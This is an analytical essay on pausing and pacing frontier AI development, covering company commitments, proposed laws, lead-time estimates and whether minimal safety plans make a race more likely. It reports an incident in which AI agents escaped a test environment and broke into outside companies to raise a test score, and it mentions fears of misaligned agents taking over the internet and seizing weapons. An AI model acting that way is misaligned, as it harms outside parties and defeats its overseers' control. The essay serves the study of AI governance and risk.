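Human cloning and the genetic modification of children have stayed rare for much longer. Grace found this notable because countries barely pursue them, even though there is no explicit agreement against them and modified citizens might make a country more competitive. A scientist in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies went to prison, which suggests that China will sometimes hold back a useful technology. Stigma and national laws seem to have had most of the effect that a treaty would have. But a country would wait decades for any advantage from modified children, while an AI company can start earning money from a new model on the day it goes on sale. AI is also hard to stigmatize because people already use it at work.

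The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace put the worldwide death toll from the infection at 500,000 a year. The agency could impose the ban alone because drug companies need its permission to test a vaccine on people. AI companies have not needed permission to train a model, and the agency did not have to worry about a hostile country finishing the vaccine first. The case is also a warning that caution can lead to deaths, though nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a working vaccine.

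Grace's list shows that restraint sometimes succeeds, but not how often, because she was only collecting examples of it. She added that economic pressure is often weaker than people think, even when nobody is resisting it. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

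She also thought people exaggerate how much coordination restraint needs. People around the world avoid eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If developers became convinced that a certain kind of AI would kill them, they would need little persuading not to build it. Some people who build AI now say publicly that it could be catastrophic, so one can check how far they have acted accordingly.

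### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and that July he announced his own AI company. No leading developer paused. More than three years after the letter, OpenAI held back some work on a new model. Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, described this as one of the first times a developer had publicly slowed a model for security reasons.

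Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the companies were right not to pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research but less convincing about politics, because governments could have spent the time drafting laws or developing inspection equipment, which is still not ready.

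On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its training.

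A week later, employees of companies building frontier AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Amodei and staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta. By the next day there were more than 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

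These signatories had far more influence over AI development than most of the 2023 signatories, but they asked for much less. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported them, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

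OpenAI reached that point sooner than its statement suggested. On August 7 it said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, introduced universal monitoring of the model and kept testing it. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face break-in and the early findings about Astra as the company's reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

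These were real changes of behaviour, but OpenAI had still launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, five weeks after the first announcement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that people were using it so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The same week, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. We can't tell whether the August measures delayed Astra, or by how much, without knowing when OpenAI had first meant to release it.

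This episode is relevant to Cappelen and colleagues' argument that an early accident might end AI development before it becomes more dangerous. The break-in hurt nobody, so it was a much weaker shock than the earlier example, in which a million people died. It still led to better monitoring, a few weeks of interrupted training and a good deal of public concern, but it did not lead anyone to stop development for good.

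### The September call and the White House accord

Amodei went further in September and asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

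Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

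Altman supported Amodei's call to slow down within days and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He accepts that slowing down would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also responded favourably, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

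The leaders of several large AI companies now say they believe in the risk, which complicates Karnofsky's 2023 claim that most AI builders don't. If they mean it, their race has more in common with a stag hunt than with a prisoner's dilemma. But they may not mean it, and a leader can also support a slowdown for commercial reasons. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agreed that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he thought regulators should set the pace.

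David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the opposite reply. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports his argument that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. He is right about a company acting alone, as OpenAI had just shown, so such a company can't blame Washington for its own speed. But some companies would slow down only if their competitors did too, and antitrust law may treat an agreement to hold back new products as collusion. Amodei therefore wanted a waiver from the US government.

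Even without the legal problem, the companies would struggle to agree. Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how difficult pacing is, and that getting every frontier developer to accept the same method would be even harder.

The White House chose to promote precautions. On September 29 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3 the administration said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These are promises until the deadlines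 pass, but if the companies keep them, development should become more careful. Auditors and safety teams don't by themselves limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

### What Amodei proposed in November

On November 30, Amodei published a more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible US law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would be mandatory. The government could block a release, and even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

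The most novel part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

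He again rejected a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that last point. So even Anthropic does not treat development as inevitable in all circumstances. But the promise is hard to rely on, because the company would decide for itself whether its belief had changed, and it has a large financial interest in keeping it.

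Anthropic also acted alone, postponing pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without authorization.

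Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It then delayed a model unilaterally, so a company can act more cautiously than it promised, as well as less cautiously.

| Announced | What the company stopped | What it continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 7 | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Testing Astra |
| OpenAI, August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run until further notice | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
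| Anthropic, November 30 | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Other research, and sales of its current models |

Anthropic will also try its own waiting period, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90. Häggström (2026) harshly criticised this plan in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. After the November essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. Even if AI needed six more generations to become dangerously capable, which he called an optimistic assumption, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

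Investors did not seem alarmed either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One morning's rise is weak evidence that investors thought the measures would cost the company almost nothing.

OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei published his. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Those limits would apply to how capable AI eventually becomes, so a company could respect them and still develop AI as fast as possible until it reached them.

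Sacks called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, meaning that a company wants rules that protect it from competitors. Some of the proposals could have that effect, since large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones, but the waiting period would mostly bind frontier companies, including Anthropic. Congress may be more receptive than Sacks because Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). But a president who listens to Sacks could still veto a bill.

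### What a delay costs in lead time

A company that fears losing its lead needs to know how much of that lead a delay would use up, which may be less than the length of the delay. Anthropic's researchers can develop better methods and improve existing models while its pretraining run is on hold, so the run may go better once it starts.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of delays. A six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait after every AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two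 months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five, on the generous assumptions that the wait started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

For a company six months ahead, the shortest lead Karnofsky gave Magma, the costs would be roughly these if its rivals did not slow down at all:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2% |
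| 14-day wait after each model | 2 to 4 weeks | 8 to 15% |
| 60 to 90-day wait after each model | 2 to 5 months | 33 to 83% |

The estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. If they are even roughly right, Anthropic's voluntary measures would take little from a company with a comfortable lead, but a company only a month ahead would lose half its lead or more to the 14-day wait alone. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would badly hurt a single company with close rivals. If it applied to every American developer, none would fall behind another, but the American lead over China would shrink.

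The risk of a pause depends heavily on how long that lead is and how Chinese companies make progress. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and all the American ones stop for a year. If it advances entirely through its own research, it catches up after six months and ends the year six months ahead. If half of its progress comes from copying American models, it can still catch up in six months, but it then has nothing left to copy, so it moves at half speed and ends the year three months ahead. A pause is therefore less risky if rivals depend on the leader, though the leader loses its lead in both cases.

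Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland doesn't dispute that the lead is long enough for a modest delay, but he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

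Their disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would provide at most five months of that time. The rest would have to come from a longer wait, from governments blocking models that are too capable for their safeguards, or from an international agreement. So the November proposal may be too small even by Amodei's own standard.

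### Stopping, going slower and taking more care

The defenders' first premise is that development will proceed regardless. This can mean that nobody will stop it, that nobody will slow it down, or that nobody will make it more careful, and the evidence is very different for each.

No frontier developer has stopped, and the two that have done the most to slow down say they intend to keep building. So it is reasonable to plan for development to continue over the next few years. But three years of refusing to pause don't show that nobody ever will, especially since leaders who once dismissed the idea now discuss it with their rivals.

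Development has slowed slightly. If the full automation of AI research would otherwise arrive in a year, a two-week delay amounts to about 4 per cent. That is within the 5 per cent of its speed that Clymer thought Magma could give up for safety while remaining competitive. Anthropic is therefore slowing down about as much as a plan for reckless conditions already allows, which supports the defenders' second premise better than Amodei's language suggests. But Grace warned against treating a small effect as no effect, for example by assuming that a delay is worthless because it can't last forever. A legally required wait of two or three months would give safety researchers far more time than Hobbhahn's imaginary company would tolerate, and people who assume that speed is fixed would never ask for one.

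The biggest change has been in how carefully companies work. Within about four months of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had tightened its monitoring and test environments, and Anthropic had let outside evaluators in and moved staff to safety work. Some of these measures closely resemble those in the minimal plans. They show that a frightened company will accept precautions it previously did without, but not that the models have become safe. Companies under less public scrutiny may have done nothing.

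That makes it more useful to have a plan ready before an incident. In the worked example, developers had a 50 per cent chance of following the strong plan, and the plan lowered the total risk by 4 percentage points. If an incident raised that chance to 80 per cent, the benefit would rise to 6.4 points. The same incident might also persuade governments to slow the race. If it cut the probability of reckless conditions from 80 to 60 per cent, the plan's benefit would fall to 4.8 points, but the shift itself would have lowered the total risk by 5 points. Anyone offering a minimal plan after an incident would do well to ask for more time too.

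## Testing whether a plan helps to create the conditions it assumes

A plan, like an incident, can change how likely a reckless race is. If a plan makes reckless conditions more likely, it does harm that the formula p × a × r leaves out. The defenders' fifth premise assumes that this doesn't happen.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of problem in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to do things that make it true. He gave the example of a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the rumour comes true because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Afterwards, whoever spread the rumour appears to have been right all along. Merton thought wars could start in the same way, when two countries believe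 that war is inevitable and each builds up its defences in response to the other's.

The belief that AI development will be reckless already had some basis when the first minimal plans appeared, because companies were competing hard. A plan could therefore at most make reckless conditions more likely than they already were. The feedback effect, *d*, is the number of percentage points that a plan adds to the probability of reckless conditions.

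### How large a feedback effect a plan can survive

In the worked example, the probability of reckless conditions, p, was 80 per cent. Without a plan, the risk of catastrophe was 30 per cent in reckless conditions (R) and 5 per cent in careful ones (C). A plan lowers the risk in reckless conditions by an average of s = a × r points, which is 5 for the strong plan and 1 for the weak one.

If nobody makes the plan, the total risk is

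p × R + (1 − p) × C

If somebody makes it, reckless conditions become less dangerous but more likely, and the total risk is

(p + d) × (R − s) + (1 − p − d) × C

Subtracting the risk without the plan from the risk with it leaves

change in risk = d × (R − s − C) − p × s

Here p × s is the plan's benefit, the same as before. The cost is the extra probability of reckless conditions, d, multiplied by how much more dangerous those conditions are than careful ones even when a plan exists. The plan lowers the total risk only if the cost is smaller than the benefit:

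d < p × s / (R − s − C)

| | Strong plan | Weak plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in risk in reckless conditions (s) | 5 points | 1 point |
| Benefit without feedback (p × s) | 4 points | 0.8 points |
| Remaining gap between reckless and careful conditions (R − s − C) | 20 points | 24 points |
| Feedback effect at which the plan stops helping | 20 points | 3.3 points |

A feedback effect of 20 percentage points would raise p from 80 to 100 per cent, making reckless conditions certain. Even then, the total risk under the strong plan would be 25 per cent, the same as without the plan. The weak plan does more harm than good if it raises p above 83.3 per cent.

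Both limits are lower if reckless conditions were less likely to begin with. If p is 50 per cent, the limit on feedback is 12.5 points for the strong plan and 2.1 for the weak one. If p is 20 per cent, the limits are 5 points and 0.8. Someone who is unsure whether conditions will be reckless therefore has much more reason to worry about feedback than someone who is nearly certain they will be. Optimism about the plan also matters a lot. If each of the strong plan's three inputs is really half as large as its author supposes, its limit drops from 20 points to 2.1.

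### How a plan could worsen the conditions

A rival may read a plan as a decision to race. Clymer advised Magma, a hypothetical company, to advance at close to full speed until AI made software research about three times faster. If a real company publicly adopted that advice, a rival considering whether to slow down would learn that even the company's safety staff did not expect the company to slow down.

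How much this matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose the two are in a stag hunt in which racing alone is worth 9, so each should stop only if it thinks the other has at least a 50 per cent chance of stopping. A plan that lowers both sides' estimates of that chance from 55 to 45 per cent makes both race instead of pausing. If racing alone is worth 2, each needs only a one in nine chance that the other will stop, so the same plan changes nothing. It also changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma or with a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary, because the rival races anyway. The effect on rivals is therefore probably close to zero in most situations and large in a few.

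Officials may conclude that companies are coping. A minister who hears that the leading companies have a plan against AI takeover has less reason to fight for a difficult law, especially if the briefing leaves out the 10 to 20 per cent risk that remains. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a similar complacency. They fear that if AI appears to be aligned, governments and companies will relax, just as states came to behave as if nuclear deterrence would work forever because it had worked so far. They were writing about apparent success in aligning AI, and a plan is only a hope of success, so its effect should be weaker. It might even go the other way. An official who reads that the roadmap's own authors think takeover may be its most likely result could decide that companies are not coping at all, in which case d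 is negative. (A plan might also make people tolerate a risk they would otherwise reject, but that does not change how likely the conditions are.)

Finally, talented people may work on coping with reckless conditions instead of changing them. Suppose a group of researchers would otherwise have helped to design inspections for a treaty and lowered p by 2 points. If they work on the weak plan instead, losing that reduction amounts to more than half of the feedback the plan can have before it does more harm than good. The same loss came up when comparing a plan with making careful conditions more likely, so an estimate should count it only once. There is no such loss for an engineer who would never have worked on treaties. But newcomers to the field have not yet chosen what to work on, and if most of the plans they read assume a race, more of them may choose to prepare for one.

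### What race talk has done

The claim that the United States is racing China to superintelligence has reached far more people than any minimal plan, so its effects give some idea of how strong the feedback could be. People who propose minimal plans think nobody should race, while many people who talk about a race want to win it. But both groups take the race as given, and a lobbyist can quote that part of a plan without the rest.

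In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had become more critical. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) shows that he found it plausible that AI could one day give the leader a lasting global advantage. But he and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential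 policy advisers were not convinced that artificial general intelligence was imminent, and that China's leaders had not made it a national priority.

American companies have found the story useful. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, though his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of a race has weakened regulation at home and reduced international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Companies that dislike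 regulation would presumably have found other arguments against it, but this one also appeals to people with no stake in the industry.

The effect on China is harder to establish. Mateusz, who did his research at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also worked, argued in early 2025 that rivals tend to respond to a national project by starting their own. His examples were the space race and the Soviet Union's response to the Manhattan Project. The American commission had recommended a similar project for AI, and he thought it might bring about the arms race it claimed to be responding to.

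The nuclear example supports him, but it also suggests that actions matter more than talk. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project during the war, and Stalin turned a small Soviet effort into a crash programme after Hiroshima. The Americans had started theirs partly because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 they had evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost nobody followed him, and the work continued.

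Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, pointed out that Chinese leaders also hear what American companies tell Washington. If they believe that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, they have reason to catch up or to stop the Americans by force. She described a feedback loop in which each side's efforts justify the other's. As evidence, she cited China's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and its $47.5 billion semiconductor fund, announced in May 2024. But China took these steps in response to a policy that hurt it, since the United States had already restricted its access to advanced chips. A safety plan on a blog doesn't hurt China in that way.

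In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) suggest that the race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more, which confirms the other's fear. They add that racing also speeds up rivals, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

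If knowledge leaks this easily, knowledge about safety should too, which is a reason to publish plans. Rendall and colleagues note that no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A published safety method could similarly help a Chinese developer without making it more eager to race.

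The critics also say that China still is not racing to superintelligence, which counts against the idea that talk creates races. *Transformer* dates American fears of losing to China from 2017. Nine years later, China's main national AI strategy did not mention artificial general intelligence, and its new five-year plan promised only to "explore development paths" for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, also concluded that no such race was under way, though some people believed one had started. According to Mateusz, advocates of racing usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did. That claim does not fit this record very well either.

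China could still change course, and Rendall and colleagues think it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. But if years of advertisements and Senate hearings have not yet had that effect, a technical document about monitoring AI is unlikely to. The danger looks greater in the United States, where officials already hear that they must choose between regulation and winning. A minimal plan could give them a more comfortable reason not to regulate companies.

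### How to estimate the feedback effect

Most of this evidence concerns whether feedback exists and gives little indication of its size. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) warn that the arms race framing can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, but that warning is compatible with a d of 1 point or 30. *Transformer* gives a more specific example from 2025, when the US government published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a believable account of how race talk can weaken the cautious side in another country, but it is one remark about a government strategy.

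Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which some officials read a summary of a minimal plan and others read an unrelated text, and all are then asked whether they would support a legal waiting period between new models. If opinion is about evenly divided, researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. To detect a difference of 3.3 points, they would need about 3,500 in each group, which is far more than the number of officials with much say over AI policy. Researchers could therefore detect an effect large enough to cancel the strong plan's benefit, but they would probably miss one just large enough to cancel the weak plan's.

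Researchers would also need to convert the answers into a value for d. If support for a law falls by 10 points, its chance of passing may hardly change in a legislature where it was certain to fail, but could drop a great deal where the vote was close. Adding a third group could make the experiment more useful in practice. That group would read the same plan plus a request for more time, which would show whether a few extra paragraphs remove the effect.

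Researchers could also look for feedback in public documents. *Transformer* reports that OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Researchers could count how often companies cite their safety plans when arguing against binding rules, and check whether companies cite a rival's change, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, when they weaken their own policies. This would show how people use a plan, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. An author can run an easier test before publishing by asking a few people in government and at rival companies to read a draft and say what they would conclude from it.

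### The work that a plan leaves out

The reader who objected that Hobbhahn's plan left out work that might make governments act still thought it reasonable to assume that governments would not react in time, but was unsure that the US government would stay passive. A new administration was about to take office, an accident or a striking demonstration might change officials' attitudes, and ChatGPT had already prompted more government interest than many people had expected. The reader suggested writing another plan for the same short period that relied mainly on government oversight.

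Hobbhahn did not dispute the objection and replied that he would love to see somebody write a similar plan about governance. He had found writing his own a good exercise in setting priorities and thought a governance plan might bring out useful ideas. Like Shlegeris, he was content for somebody else to work on changing the conditions. That is fine if somebody does and the same people read both plans. Another reader doubted that the two plans could be separate, because any good way to resolve the tension between countries would have to go through governments. A third wanted a treaty ready in case a sudden rise in official interest created a brief chance to sign one.

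Later events partly support these readers. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, companies signed the White House accord. The accord set no limit on speed, so a plan that relied on the government to slow the race would still have failed. But a company whose plan had no role for government would have had no requests ready when the government took an interest.

### Influence, ways out and other people's assumptions

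Defenders can answer that they have very little influence on the race. Most minimal plans are blog posts, and it is hard to imagine China's leaders or an American president changing course because of one. But an author nobody listens to won't persuade developers to follow the plan either. In the worked example, the strong plan can withstand 2 points of feedback for every 5 points of probability that developers follow it, while the weak plan can withstand only 1 for every 6. The defence works if the author has much more influence over precautions than over the race. This is often true of a researcher who persuades a safety team to monitor its models, because rivals and regulators may never notice. It is less true of a chief executive, whose plans attract wide attention.

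A plan can also include steps to escape the conditions it assumes. Larsen and Greenblatt's roadmap does this by using AI labour to gain time, which they consider important at every stage. Some of the company's AI systems would work on tools for checking compliance with an international agreement. For example, an AI might inspect a rival's computing and report only whether the rival was complying. Other systems would look for secret projects or demonstrate the dangers of AI, so that governments became more willing to make sacrifices for a delay. If this succeeded, the company might be able to switch to something closer to Plan A.

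Provisions of this kind lower d. Suppose the weak plan would raise the probability of reckless conditions by 5 points, which is enough to make it worse than having no plan. If the provisions lower that probability by 2 points, the net increase is 3 points and the plan is barely worth having.

The roadmap assumes a lead of one to twelve months, but the AI Futures Project expects verification technology to need a year or two of work. AI labour might shorten the research, but governments would still have to negotiate, and they would have more time to do so if the work started earlier.

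Some of the roadmap's ways of buying time could also make the race worse. They include research on missiles and drones that could strike data centres, and on missile defences that could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. Larsen and Greenblatt recognise that this would be dangerous, partly because AI systems might seize the weapons. It would also be a very clear sign to a rival that the company and its government meant to win. If Katzke and Futerman are right about pre-emptive attacks, a company that tried to extend its lead in this way might provoke a war instead.

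A more peaceful option in the roadmap is for the leading company to stop making its AI more capable and let rivals overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever took the lead. The company would give up so much that governments and competitors would have to believe it was afraid. Larsen and Greenblatt think chief executives would almost certainly refuse, and that competitors might not use the research. But they also think stopping may look obviously right in hindsight. Including the option at least reminds a company's leaders that they are choosing to race.

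The defenders can also point out that plans for careful conditions make assumptions too. Plan A assumes an America that makes only good choices, so it seems unfair to criticise a minimal plan for assuming bad ones. Both are equally legitimate ways to plan, but they can change what happens in opposite directions. Plan A makes a deal more likely and the world safer if it persuades people that a deal is possible, whereas a minimal plan makes the race more likely and the world more dangerous if it persuades them that a deal is impossible. Plan A could also do harm, by making companies so confident of a deal that they neglect precautions they would need without one.

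### Finding the assumptions that readers could change

Michael Dickens, who counted the eight conditions behind Google's plan, worries about plans that need many things to go right at once. Minimal plans have an advantage by this standard because they don't need governments or rivals to cooperate. But the earlier figure of 43 per cent, for eight independent conditions at 90 per cent each, assumes that the plan itself doesn't change these probabilities. If one of the conditions is that rivals don't speed up, and publishing the plan lowers its probability from 90 to 70 per cent, the chance that all eight hold drops to about 33 per cent.

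Dickens wants broader plans, in which some measures still work if the conditions for others fail. If three measures each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough is 87.5 per cent. For the same reason, a company could prepare for both reckless and careful conditions. It would have to divide its staff between them, but rivals and officials who read the plan would have less reason to think the company considered the race inevitable.

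An author can check for feedback by listing everything the plan takes as given and noting who could change it. The author should then mark each assumption that likely readers could change. Hobbhahn's plan might produce this list:

| What the plan takes as given | Who could change it | Marked? |
|---|---|---|
| No major breakthrough in alignment techniques | Researchers can try, but nobody can decide to have one | No |
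| Human-level AI by 2027 | Leaders of frontier developers, by slowing down | Yes |
| Nobody is willing to stop racing | Leaders of frontier developers, and governments | Yes |
| Governments do not react in time | Officials and the people who advise them | Yes |
| The company accepts no more than three months' delay | The company's own leaders | Yes |

A similar list for Shlegeris's ten employees would have fewer marks, because they have little influence over how rushed their company is. A plan that only they read will probably have little effect on the conditions it assumes. If their employer's leaders will read it too, the author should go through the list again with those leaders in mind.

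For each marked assumption, the author should add what would change it and what the company should do if it changed. If the plan is still likely to have a feedback effect, the author should estimate that effect and compare it with the break-even value. The three-month limit on delay is the easiest place to start, because Hobbhahn imagines advising the people who set it. Anthropic's postponed training run and Amodei's proposed waiting period show that company leaders sometimes change their minds about delay. They are more likely to accept a delay of six months or a year if the plan explains how they could use the extra time.

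## Deciding who may treat reckless development as given

An outside researcher who assumes that companies will race is predicting what other people will do, but a chief executive who assumes this is partly predicting their own decisions, which could make the assumption false. The defenders' first premise may therefore justify the researcher's plan but not the executive's, even if the two plans are identical.

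Every planner has to take something as given. *AI 2040* takes the arrival of superintelligence as given, but not its date, because it holds that people can slow superintelligence down but can't stave it off, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It is harder to know what to do about a wrong that the planners themselves are likely to commit. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people may treat their own future wrongdoing as a fixed fact. Neither they nor the logicians and economists who worked on related problems were writing about AI companies. The applications to AI that follow are new, and these writers might not accept them.

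### Professor Procrastinate

The philosopher Holly Smith introduced the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in an influential 1986 paper. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get mediocre comments and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. She is able to write it, but if she agrees to, she will never actually do it.

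Actualists think she should decline, because they judge each choice by what would actually happen if she made it. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her, and her laziness doesn't excuse her from taking it.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. In a version of the case with higher stakes, the missing review leads to the student's death, and possibilism still implies that the professor ought to agree. Possibilists reply that she has two duties: she ought to agree and write the review, but given that she won't write it, she ought to decline.

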